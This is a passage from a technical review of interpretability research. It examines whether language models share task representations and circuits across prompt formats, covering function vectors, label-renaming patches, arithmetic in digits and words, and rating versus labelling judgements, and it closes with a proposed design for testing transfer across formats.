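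Nadaf's counts also imply that more than half of the vector pairs in every model had a cosine similarity above 0.80. The earlier finding that cosine similarity barely helps to predict transfer therefore mostly concerns similar vectors. It may not extend to nearly orthogonal pairs, like those from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

### What the test prompt already says

The biggest limitation of this experiment is that nearly every template specifies the task. The task is already clear from a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", so a vector can raise accuracy without encoding the task of giving the capital.

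The vector might instead carry the form of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B named the right capital only 8% of the time without a vector or examples, but 84% with five examples, so its weights clearly stored most of the capitals. Scoring checked the first five tokens for the answer, so without help the model was probably continuing many of the sentences in some other way. A vector that only conveyed "give a short answer immediately" could correct much of this in any template. Adding the vector for plurals to prompts about capitals would show how much of the gain depends on the task.

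Nadaf's extraction method also favours transfer. Both averages come from the same template, so subtracting one from the other removes anything the template contributes equally to both, much as subtracting each format's mean does. The reported accuracies are for the best layer and strength, so they are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

Todd and colleagues used templates that didn't name the task, and their function vectors scored about 15 points lower with them. This may be a more realistic estimate of the effect of a change in wording, though it comes from an older model, GPT-J.

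Testing a method in several templates doesn't test whether representations transfer between them. For example, *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) reports results for three templates, but always applies a vector in the template it was extracted from. This shows whether the method works in each template, but the representations could still differ across all three.

### Working out the answer before naming it

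Renamed labels allow a cleaner test because the model can't identify the task from the label words. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) proposes that models given such prompts first infer the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, then verbalize it as one of the label words in the prompt.

Their main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the hypothesis by moving activity between two prompts:

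1. The source prompt labels its examples "true" and "false". The model's answer to its final pair of sentences is "true".
2. The receiving prompt labels its examples "cat" and "dog", where "cat" means true. It ends with a different pair of sentences, and the model's answer is "dog".
3. The residual stream at the last token of the source prompt replaces the one in the receiving prompt, after a chosen layer.

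If the answer is still "dog", the patch had no effect. If it is "true", the source activity already contained the label word. If it is "cat", the patch must have carried the answer in a form that later layers could convert into the receiving prompt's labels. Tao and colleagues called the share of "cat" answers the flip rate, and considered a rate of 70% adequate evidence and 90% very strong evidence.

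In Gemma 7B, flip rates were generally very low up to layer 17 and at least 70% in nearly all settings from layer 18 to 20. From layer 21, the model gradually switched to giving the source prompt's own label. The same sequence appeared in three other models and in two other tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and sorting news stories into four topics. The table shows the layers where the swap worked.

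| Model | Number of layers | Sentence pairs, "cat"/"dog" | Film reviews, "cat"/"dog" | News topics, "a"/"b"/"c"/"d" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–19 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 15–19 | 17 | 16–18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 24–29 | 24–27 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 34–52 | 39–52 | 35–47 |

The swap was less reliable with four news topics. Some of the errors were words like "science", "technology" and "politics", which weren't labels in either prompt but often described the right topic. This suggests that the activity in these layers represents what the answer means. With only two labels, it could have represented just "the first kind" or "the second kind".

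The patch might have carried only the source prompt's sentences, leaving the later layers to solve the task from scratch. To check this, Tao and colleagues kept "true" and "false" as the labels in both prompts but gave the source prompt a different task, such as telling government documents from fiction. If the later layers had solved the task from scratch, they would have applied the receiving prompt's task. Instead, in all but one setting, the output matched the source task's answer more often than chance, at layers where the renamed-label swap still had an effect. The results were less consistent than in the main experiment, and some models did poorly on the replacement tasks to begin with.

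These experiments transfer the answer to one query, not a task representation in the sense of a function vector. The results therefore show that prompts with different labels lead to a common intermediate answer. The steps before it are probably also shared, but different attention heads could still produce the same answer in the two prompts.

Renaming the labels can also lower accuracy a lot, even if the answer has a common form. On one set of sentence pairs, switching from "true" and "false" to "cat" and "dog" lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 89% to 70%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 96% to 95%. Tao and colleagues mostly analysed settings with accuracy above 70%, so their results mainly describe cases where the model remains fairly accurate with the new labels.

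### How the label gets attached

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes the second step in more detail. It studies sentence classification with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each label token in the examples ends up storing both which label it is and the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, attention heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the label from the tokens whose class matches.

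Gao and Gao changed the prompt in two ways to separate the two kinds of information. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout affected the answer mainly through the attention values at the label tokens, which determine what a head copies. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class affected the answer mainly through the keys, which determine where a head attends. Using a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect.

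This fits the idea that the model works out the class first and then finds a name for it. But when the labels were the concept's own words, these heads accounted only for the part of the model's preference that followed the examples, and the part that followed the words' meaning came from elsewhere. Replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary ones may therefore remove a second way of reaching the answer, as well as changing the final word.

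The labels in the examples also limit the model's answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six base models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts with eight examples that all had the same label, followed by a query whose right answer was the other label. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model. This is somewhat reasonable, since the rule "always answer 'cat'" fits eight examples labelled "cat". But when Liu used a mixture of five nonsense labels, the probability of the meaningful answer "dog" was still below 0.2%.

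Liu also reports that the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B ranked the right answer above the wrong one nearly 100% of the time, before later layers overrode it. This doesn't clearly add to the evidence for separate inference and labelling steps, because the test counted only queries about dogs. Middle layers that always ranked "dog" above "cat" would have produced the same result.

### When the score depends on the form of the answer

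Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about transfer. Their small preprint covers models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They replaced the activity at the example tokens of one prompt with activity from a prompt for another task or format, and found that the tokens of the example answers mattered most. Transfer was 0% between writing a word in capitals ("CAT") and doing the same with a full stop ("CAT."), and between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". It was 95–100% between the sentiment labels "positive"/"negative" and "good"/"bad", but 25–55% when one of the label sets was "+" and "−". Cheng and Zhang conclude that models encode templates for the output instead of abstract tasks. Each comparison used only 10 or 20 prompts.

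The scoring makes this conclusion hard to support, because an answer counted as transfer only if it was correct for the source prompt. Suppose a model represents "write in capitals" identically with and without the full stop, and adds the full stop in a separate step. Replacing one representation with the other would then change nothing, so the model would still write "CAT." and score 0%. The score can therefore be 0% whether the two formats share the task representation fully or not at all.

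The high scores for sentiment have the opposite problem. An answer to a "good"/"bad" prompt counted as transfer only if it was "positive" or "negative", so the patch must have carried over the label words. This would be expected if label tokens store their own identity, as Gao and Gao found. The scores don't show whether the two prompts represent sentiment in the same way, because both require the same judgement.

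Separating the task from its form requires two prompts that differ in both. One could patch activity from a prompt that capitalizes words without a full stop into one that repeats them with a full stop. An output of "CAT." would show that the patch had transferred the operation but not the form. The experiment with renamed labels had this advantage, because neither prompt's original answer was "cat".

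### Mild and severe changes

Rewording the text around a query seems to be a mild change, as does renaming labels when each label keeps one meaning throughout the prompt. Translation is also fairly mild as long as the model still has to produce a word. Replacing examples with instructions is intermediate, since it changes many of the heads with the largest effects but the two formats still share other task-related activity. Switching from open-ended questions to multiple choice is the most severe change that researchers have tested. Changes in the length or punctuation of the answer are hard to rank because the main evidence comes from a test that can't separate the task from its form.

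The news-topic experiment helps explain why multiple choice is so different. The model also had to answer with "a", "b", "c" or "d" in that experiment, but each letter stood for the same topic in every example, and an answer worked out under ordinary labels could still be converted into the right letter. In multiple choice, the letters stand for new options in every question. Having to work out what the letters mean each time is therefore probably more disruptive than answering with a letter.

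This ranking is tentative because the studies measured different things. The label experiments moved an answer at the last token, the template experiments added a vector to prompts that already named the task, and much of the evidence on multiple choice compares the directions of individual attention heads' outputs. Testing the same patch on all of these format changes in one model could produce a different ranking.

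## Whole circuits compared across formats

Most of the experiments so far compared single vectors or small sets of attention heads. A task vector covers only part of what a model does to process the question, work out the answer and write it in the right form. A circuit covers more of this computation and can include MLPs, which function vectors leave out. Comparing circuits can therefore show how much of the computation two formats share.

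### A fast estimate of patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component it tests, which is practical for a thousand attention heads but not for individual MLP neurons. Even the models of 2 to 4 billion parameters that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have about 230,000 to 350,000 such neurons.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It relies on the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when a neuron's activity changes slightly, and assumes that this rate holds for the whole replacement. Let $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(x')$ be a neuron's activity on two prompts, and $M$ a score computed from the model's output. The estimated effect of moving the neuron's activity from $x$ into the run on $x'$ is

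$$\mathrm{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}(x')$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the neuron's activity is 3.0 on $x$ and 1.0 on $x'$, and that $M$ rises at a rate of 0.04 per unit of activity. The estimate is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. Real patching might raise $M$ by only 0.05 if the effect levels off. The method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass for any number of neurons, because the backward pass computes all the gradients together.

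The estimate is least reliable where the gradient is near zero at the starting point, because the score will be small even if the full replacement would have a large effect. Li and Subramani reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over five points between the two prompts.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 base models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 2,000 problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits each.

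Every prompt included one worked example in the same format. This is in-context learning only in a weak sense, because the models had already learned to add and the example probably did little more than show what an answer should look like.

To find the neurons responsible, they paired each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. The score $M$ measures how strongly the model favors its answer to the first problem over its answer to the second, scaled to be 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. They scored the model's own answers instead of the correct ones because most of its answers in Italian were wrong. Scoring the correct answers there would have picked out neurons that could have produced them, rather than the neurons the model used.

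Both prompts contain the same numbers, so a neuron that responds only to "44" has the same activity on both and scores zero. Neurons that respond to the operation or help produce the result score high. De Varda and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores over problems and used the term "numeric circuit" for the top 1% of neurons in the digit format. A "circuit" here is a set of MLP neurons at the last token and doesn't include attention heads or connections.

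| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeric circuit (Jaccard) | Correlation between overlap and accuracy, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An index of 0.145 means that the English and numeric circuits share roughly a quarter of their neurons. For Spanish and Italian, the share is about 14% and 13%. Random sets of this size would share 1%, so the overlap is above chance, but most of the top neurons differ. Some difference is unavoidable if the answers are also in words, because the last token's activity has to produce the beginning of "66" in one format and of "sixty-six" in another.

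Models performed better on the formats with more overlap, and in English and Spanish the models with more overlap tended to be more accurate. With only 13 models, several from the same families, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for English runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. More capable models may have both higher overlap and higher accuracy without one causing the other.

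Low accuracy could cause the low overlap. The circuits for Spanish and Italian come mostly from wrong answers, and one control suggests that wrong answers depend on different neurons from right ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, a numeric circuit built from 1,600 correctly solved digit problems predicted success on verbal problems, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, but one built from 400 wrongly solved problems hardly did (−0.05 to 0.11). The second circuit is noisier because it comes from fewer problems, but the low overlap for Italian may be due as much to errors as to the language.

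### Predicting individual answers

The analysis of individual problems avoids some of these difficulties because it compares right and wrong answers within one model and one format. For each verbal problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit. This sum, called the problem's loading, estimates how much the circuit contributed to the model's preference. Correctly solved problems had higher loadings in every case with at least 30 correct answers. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

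The answer was almost always wrong when the loading was low, and more likely to be right but still far from certain when it was high. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the method predicts failure more confidently than success. The numeric circuit wouldn't guarantee success because the model can still misread a number word or write the result incorrectly.

But the asymmetry partly follows from the low accuracy. The median model got 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so predicting failure there is easy. Uncertainty about the outcome also necessarily grows as accuracy rises from zero to 50%, where it peaks. A better test of whether success depends on the numeric circuit would be to disable it on verbal problems that the model normally solves.

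In Llama 3.1 8B, they also compared loading with other predictors of correctness. Two were probes, classifiers trained on the model's activity on 2,000 digit problems labelled as right or wrong. Another was answer entropy, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each predictor explained when all of them were in one statistical model.

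| Format | Loading on the numeric circuit | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian words | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes in all three formats and needed no labelled answers. Entropy doesn't need labels either, and it was clearly the better predictor in Spanish and Italian. Loading added some information of its own in every format, but entropy is a better starting point for anyone who only wants to know which answers to distrust.

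Most of this evidence is correlational, and the attribution scores are estimates, so De Varda and colleagues also patched the numeric circuit directly, moving its neurons' activity from the plus version of each verbal problem into the minus version. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for random neurons from the same layers.

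This confirms that the neurons influence verbal answers. But that influence is only correlated with correctness, and easier problems could score higher on both. The patched activity also came from another verbal prompt, so only the list of neurons came from the digit format. Like cross-task faithfulness, the experiment doesn't test whether the neurons carry the same information in both formats.

For Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues built samples in which 80% of the answers in each format were correct. In these samples, a circuit from any of the four formats, not only digits, predicted correctness in all of them, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. This is good evidence that the formats share some arithmetic machinery, since differences in accuracy can no longer explain the result.

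### A rating or a label

Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuits that language models use when they judge text with ratings and with labels. For example, a model either rates a sentence's grammatical acceptability from 1 to 5 or labels the sentence as acceptable or unacceptable. The prompts contain no worked examples, so the study concerns judging under instructions, not few-shot learning. It covered five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and five tasks: judging grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar sentences are, restaurant and shop reviews, and the quality of chatbot replies.

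They used a form of attribution patching that scores connections between components, including those from one token position to another. They call the parts shared by the two formats' circuits the latent evaluator. The parts found in only one circuit are format-specific branches, which they think turn the judgement into a number or a word. In Gemma 3 12B's circuits for grammar, three of the 17 attention heads belonged to the shared evaluator, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit.

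A shared set of components could simply be something the model needs for everything. To check, Feldhus and colleagues set the evaluator's outputs to zero and tested the model's general knowledge, then did the same with equally many random components from outside the evaluator. These are the results for questions about clinical medicine:

| Model | Components removed | Intact model | Evaluator removed | Random components removed |
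|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 79% | 82% | 80% |

The exception is Gemma 3 12B, where removing the evaluator did far more damage than removing random components. Removing just the evaluator's three attention heads lowered the model's score to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. In this model, the parts that judge texts also seem to help recall facts.

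In the other models, judging collapsed when Feldhus and colleagues disabled the evaluator's connections, while knowledge declined less than when they removed random components. They conclude that the evaluator is specific to judgement. But the two smallest models still lost about 30 points on the medical questions. Also, the evaluator lies mainly in the middle and late layers, while the random components could come from any layer, and losing an early MLP may be especially disruptive. Choosing random components from the same layers as the evaluator would make the comparison fairer.

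### Moving a judgement between formats

The transfer experiment described earlier, which inserted the evaluator's activity from top-rated prompts into labelling prompts, tests whether the two formats represent the judgement in the same way. The table shows how often a negative label became positive in each task. Asterisks mark results from 26 or fewer pairs of prompts.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Chatbot replies |
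|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

The transfer succeeded almost every time in six of the 24 cases, four of them in Qwen 2.5 7B, and less than 10% of the time in eleven. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the label branches. They point out that entailment has three labels, so a positive signal might not single out one of them. That doesn't explain why the transfer worked so well on entailment in Qwen 2.5 7B, or why it failed in Qwen 2.5 14B on similarity, which has only two labels.

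They also tried the opposite direction, inserting activity from prompts with a positive label into rating prompts that would normally get 3 or less. The average rating usually rose slightly, but it reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs in all but two cases. Inserting activity from label prompts hardly changed the ratings even in Qwen 2.5 7B, which had responded readily to activity from rating prompts. On grammar, its ratings fell by 0.64 points on average.

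A steering experiment suggests that the evaluator's activity depends on the format. Feldhus and colleagues computed the average difference vector between the evaluator's activity on high-rated and low-rated prompts, then added twice this vector to the model's activity on other prompts. A vector from grammar ratings raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94, but one from the yes/no version of the similarity task lowered the average similarity rating from 2.86 to 2.08. Across the five models, vectors from the yes/no version changed the average similarity rating by between −0.78 and +0.43 points.

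A judgement vector could therefore transfer from grammar to entailment when both used ratings, but not from labels to ratings within one task. Feldhus and colleagues again attribute this to the format-specific branches, but the rating branch was intact and responded strongly to a vector from another task's ratings. A simpler explanation is that the same components represent "good" in one direction when the answer is a number and in another when it is a word. The three attention heads that mattered in all of Opiełka and colleagues' formats behaved similarly.

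Rewording the instruction was a much milder change. For entailment ratings in Qwen 2.5 7B, the connections in the circuits before and after rewording had a Jaccard index of 0.75, slightly higher than the index for circuits from two halves of the same data. Changing the headings as well, for example from "Premise" to "Statement A", lowered the index to 0.52. So even the names of the fields can change which connections the model uses to make a judgement, although most of the important components were the same.

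### One task, several circuits

A model may use different circuits for different examples within one format, although the comparisons so far assume that each format has one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four simple tasks that kept the relation between input and output but changed the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and tested whether it also worked on the other variants.

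| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit counted as failing if it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. Some failures may therefore be small, but others are large. In one task, the prompt listed several objects in boxes and asked what one box contained. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's normal performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

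About three quarters of the pairs come from this box task, and many of them vary the position of the object instead of the prompt format. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often a new format requires a new circuit. They do show that a circuit can fail on a variant that most people would call the same question in the same format, so if a circuit from open-ended prompts fails on multiple choice, the format may not be the only reason.

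Overlap between circuits did not predict these failures well. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Each circuit contained 5% of all connections, so all three values are far above chance.

When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in equal numbers, they found a single circuit in Llama that recovered 92% of normal performance on addition and 70% on boxes. Circuits found on each task alone did about as well on that task but failed on the other. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, and nearly all the rest were in just one of them. A circuit found by pooling prompts from several formats could likewise be a combination of format-specific circuits, even if it works in every format.

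Earlier researchers identified a few attention heads that help determine whether a model repeats a false statement from its prompt, such as "iPhone was developed by Google", or recalls the fact. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, turned the final statement into a question, among other changes. They found that the effect of intervening on these heads also varied with the prompt's structure, its subject and the model.

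### Different tasks in one format

Circuits can also overlap when the tasks are different. Li and Subramani compared six tasks, three of which were multiple choice. Two of these were sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. In the third, the model read the colours of some objects and picked the right colour from lettered options. The colour test requires no knowledge of science, yet its circuit overlapped strongly with the science circuits. With one method for finding circuits, the Jaccard indices between the colour and science circuits were 0.46 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with an average of about 0.38 over all pairs of tasks.

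Li and Subramani point to the multiple-choice format that these tasks share, and their way of measuring the circuits makes this explanation especially likely. They paired each multiple-choice prompt with a version that asked the same question but reordered the options. Subject knowledge applies equally to both versions, so the method mostly detects components that find the correct option's position and give its letter.

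Overlap between two circuits can therefore come from the format as well as the task. Two multiple-choice tasks may have nearly the same circuit only because the model handles the answer letters the same way in both. This fits the finding that multiple-choice function vectors for different concepts point in nearly the same direction.

The choice of method matters more than the task in some comparisons. With the other method, which averages gradients over five points, circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56, but the circuits that the two methods found for the same task averaged only 0.23. A comparison between two formats is therefore hard to interpret unless the same method produced both circuits.

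Much of the overlap comes from whole MLPs, which a model may need for almost any task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. Disabling another task's circuit usually hurt performance on a task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. The evaluators that Feldhus and colleagues tested by removing them were also mostly MLPs, so it's important that the researchers compared the damage with a control instead of relying on overlap.

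The format's influence on overlap was much less clear in individual neurons than in whole components. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than disabling another task's, and neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped. Even the colour and science circuits had an overlap index of at most 0.19, compared with 0.35 to 0.56 for the two sets of science questions.

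This makes the arithmetic results somewhat more convincing, because de Varda and colleagues also compared neurons. Their indices of 0.07 to 0.15 are not directly comparable with these, since they selected neurons differently and looked only at the last token. The arithmetic results also lack a baseline from another task in the same models, such as naming the larger of two numbers. If that task's circuit overlapped with the numeric addition circuit as much as the English addition circuit does, the overlap between the two addition circuits would reflect a general ability to handle numbers more than a shared way of adding them.

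## How to design a test of transfer across formats

Many results on format dependence are hard to interpret because the formats differed in several ways at once, or because the experiment had no baseline for judging an overlap or a failed transfer. Eight design choices can prevent most of these problems.

### Words, formats and corrupted prompts

Every format should use the same word pairs. If the open-ended prompts contained common adjectives and the multiple-choice prompts contained rare verbs, their vectors might differ because of the words. The model also has to do the task correctly in every format, since wrong answers may come from a different process. One solution is to keep only the words that the model gets right in all formats, and to report how many this excludes, because the remaining words may be unusually easy. Looking at each combination of task and format before averaging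 also helps. For Qwen 2.5 72B, Opiełka and colleagues found unusually large patching effects, in two distinct clusters, for the category task in French and in multiple choice. They left both datasets out of the head ranking, though the top five heads were the same either way.

The second choice is to vary one attribute at a time. An ordinary multiple-choice prompt changes the template, adds options and requires a letter, so any of these could explain a difference from an open-ended prompt. Intermediate formats separate them:

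| Format | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| Open-ended question | – |
| Open-ended question in the multiple-choice template | Headings and layout |
| Unlabelled options, answered with a word | The answer is already in the prompt |
| Lettered options, answered with a letter | The model must match the option to a label |

Opiełka and colleagues tested a version without labels, which corresponds to the third row. Testing the second row as well would have shown whether the template or the options made that version's function vectors different. As far as possible, all four formats should also have the same number of examples and end with the same token.

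The third choice is the corrupted prompt, which determines what patching can find. Shuffled answers mostly reveal heads that carry the relation between input and output, while random text in place of an instruction can also reveal heads that signal that a task is present. In multiple choice, Wong and colleagues used one corrupted prompt with a different letter for the right option and another with different content. The first is suited to finding how the model attaches the letter, and the second how it chooses the option. If two formats are tested with different kinds of corrupted prompt, their important heads may differ for that reason alone.

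### Separate prompts for selection and testing

The heads with the largest measured effects rank highest partly by chance, so their effects will look stronger on the prompts used to select them than on new prompts in the same format. A researcher who selects heads on English prompts and then compares their effects on those same prompts with their effects on French ones may therefore see a drop even if the model processes both languages identically.

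The fourth choice is to select heads, layers and steering strength on one set of prompts and test them on another. Li and Subramani found circuits with 1,000 prompts per task and used 200 others to measure the damage from removing those circuits. Davidson and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for selection and 30% for testing. Opiełka and colleagues tuned the steering strength and the number of heads on antonyms, one of the seven concepts in their results, so the antonym results may be slightly optimistic. Splitting the data by word is safest, since the same word can be an example in one prompt and the query in another.

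Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how noisy these selections are. When they patched connections in GPT-2 small one at a time, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With fast gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 25 prompts, the number Todd and colleagues used for each task, would reduce this noise to about 10% of the mean for patching and at least 20% for the fast estimates. That is enough to identify a few strong components, but not to rank many weak ones. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) discusses another problem, which is that fast estimates can miss effects that cancel out. It therefore makes sense to confirm the top components with real patching.

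The settings of a circuit-finding method can also change which circuit it finds. In one test on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how a method averaged its scores and what it used as replacement activity. The two versions found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the same task, with only about three in common. A comparison between formats should therefore use the same settings for every format, and ideally repeat the whole analysis with other settings.

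### A floor and a ceiling for similarity

The fifth choice is to compare the overlap between two formats' circuits with the overlap expected by chance and with the overlap between circuits found from two halves of one format's data. Without these comparisons, an overlap of 0.40 could be high or low. The same-format overlap is a practical ceiling, because circuits from different formats can't be expected to overlap more than circuits from the same format.

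Feldhus and colleagues estimated this ceiling by splitting their prompts at random ten times and finding a circuit of 100 connections in each half. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the average overlap between halves was 0.76 for judging grammar but only 0.44 for judging chatbot replies. Chance overlap was below 0.07 for both tasks. An overlap of 0.40 between formats would be about half the ceiling for grammar but almost at the ceiling for chatbot replies. Because the ceiling comes from circuits found with half the data, the fairest comparison between formats also uses half of each format's prompts.

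Resampling gives another estimate of a circuit's stability. Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement and searched for a circuit again on each new dataset. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. With paraphrased prompts it was 0.80, but one of the tasks had no paraphrases, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable. If a circuit for English antonyms falls well short of that, its low overlap with a French circuit is only weak evidence that the model handles French differently.

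For vectors, the sixth choice is to subtract each format's mean before comparing directions. Otherwise a large format component can hide a task component that both formats share. Each format has to include the same tasks, with equal numbers of prompts, because the mean of a format with mostly antonym prompts would contain much of the antonym representation, and subtracting it would remove much of the task component being tested. The comparison also needs a ceiling, which can be estimated from the cosine between two halves of the data in one format. If the antonym vectors from two halves of the English data have a cosine of only 0.5 after the subtraction, a cosine of 0.45 between English and French is nearly as high as the data allow.

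### Controls and scoring

The seventh choice is to test transfer in both directions, because it can work in one and fail in the other, and to include two kinds of control. A random vector of the same length shows how adding any vector of that size affects the model. A vector for another task in the same source format is a stricter control, because it has the same layout and language as the vector under test and differs only in the task. If a French plural vector makes the model give English antonyms as often as a French antonym vector does, the effect is not specific to antonyms. The choice of heads also needs a control. When Davidson and colleagues built vectors from heads unrelated to either prompting style, or from the lowest-scoring heads, accuracy was no better than without a vector.

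The eighth choice is to score the task and the form of the answer separately. In the "salty" example from Opiełka and colleagues, the function vector from French prompts mostly promoted *sucré* and *doux*, so a score that counts only "sweet" would record almost no transfer. Counting the French words as the right task in the wrong language avoids this mistake. If the score uses only the first token, each possible answer must begin with a different token.

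### A design for antonyms and synonyms

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents each of two tasks, "give the opposite" and "give a synonym", the same way across three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French, and English with unlabelled options. If the template stays the same, the second and third formats each differ from the first in one attribute, either the language or the presence of options. The researcher could later add a fourth format with lettered options.

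Every query word needs both an antonym and a synonym, so that the same words can be used in both tasks. For "begin", these might be "end" and "start". For the French *commencer*, they might be *finir* and *débuter*. The options for "begin" would then be "end", "start" and two unrelated words. The model can't succeed by picking the only related word, and its choice shows which task it is doing.

Two tasks in three formats make six cells. With 300 query words, the researcher could use 100 to select heads and compute their average outputs in each cell, 100 to choose the layers, and 100 for the final test. A patch replaces the selected heads' outputs at the last token with their averages from one of the cells. Each cell can supply the activity and each can receive it, which gives 36 combinations:

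| Source of the activity | Combinations | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 6 | Damage from the patch itself |
| Other task, same format | 6 | How well the patch works when formats match |
| Same task, other format | 12 | Whether the patch changes the form of the answer |
| Other task, other format | 12 | Whether the task transfers |

The last row is the main test. For example, activity from a French antonym prompt is inserted into an English prompt with synonym examples. Before the insertion, the model answers "begin" with "start". If it now answers "end", the task transferred without the language, and if it answers *finir*, both transferred. Inserting English synonym activity into a French prompt tests the opposite direction.

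The plural task serves as the wrong-task control. With only two tasks, a patch that only disrupts "give a synonym" might make the model default to antonyms. Patching in plural activity from the same format would reveal this. Patching plural activity from three formats into six receiving cells adds 18 combinations, and patching a random vector into each cell adds six. With 100 test words, the total is 6,000 patched runs for each choice of layers.

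Let $s$ be the share of test words for which the answer switches to the source's task, in whatever language. The transfer ratio is

$$T = \frac{s_{\text{other format}} - s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{same format}} - s_{\text{control}}}$$

In an invented example, activity from English antonym prompts switches 80% of answers in English synonym prompts, activity from French antonym prompts switches 52%, and activity from plural prompts in either language switches 10%. Then $T = (52 - 10)/(80 - 10) = 0.6$. With 100 words, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so detecting small differences between formats would require more words.

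A second kind of patch adds the difference between the tasks to the heads' outputs instead of replacing them. This difference is the French antonym average minus the French synonym average, so anything that French contributes equally to both tasks cancels out. The heads' own English activity stays in place. Adding the English difference in the same way shows how well this kind of patch works when the formats match.

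| Measurement | One shared representation | Separate representations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output from another format | Switches the task and keeps the receiving prompt's language | Fails, or brings the source's language with it |
| Only the difference between the tasks | Works about as well as the difference from the same format | Has little effect |
| Overlap of important heads | Near the ceiling | Near chance |
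| Cosine after subtracting format means | Near the ceiling | Near zero |

The third hypothesis is a shared core with format-specific output, the pattern that Feldhus and colleagues propose for judging texts. It predicts that patching heads in the middle layers will give the result in the left column and patching heads in late layers will give the result in the right column. The researcher has to patch the two groups separately, because patching them together could produce *finir* under either the second or the third hypothesis.

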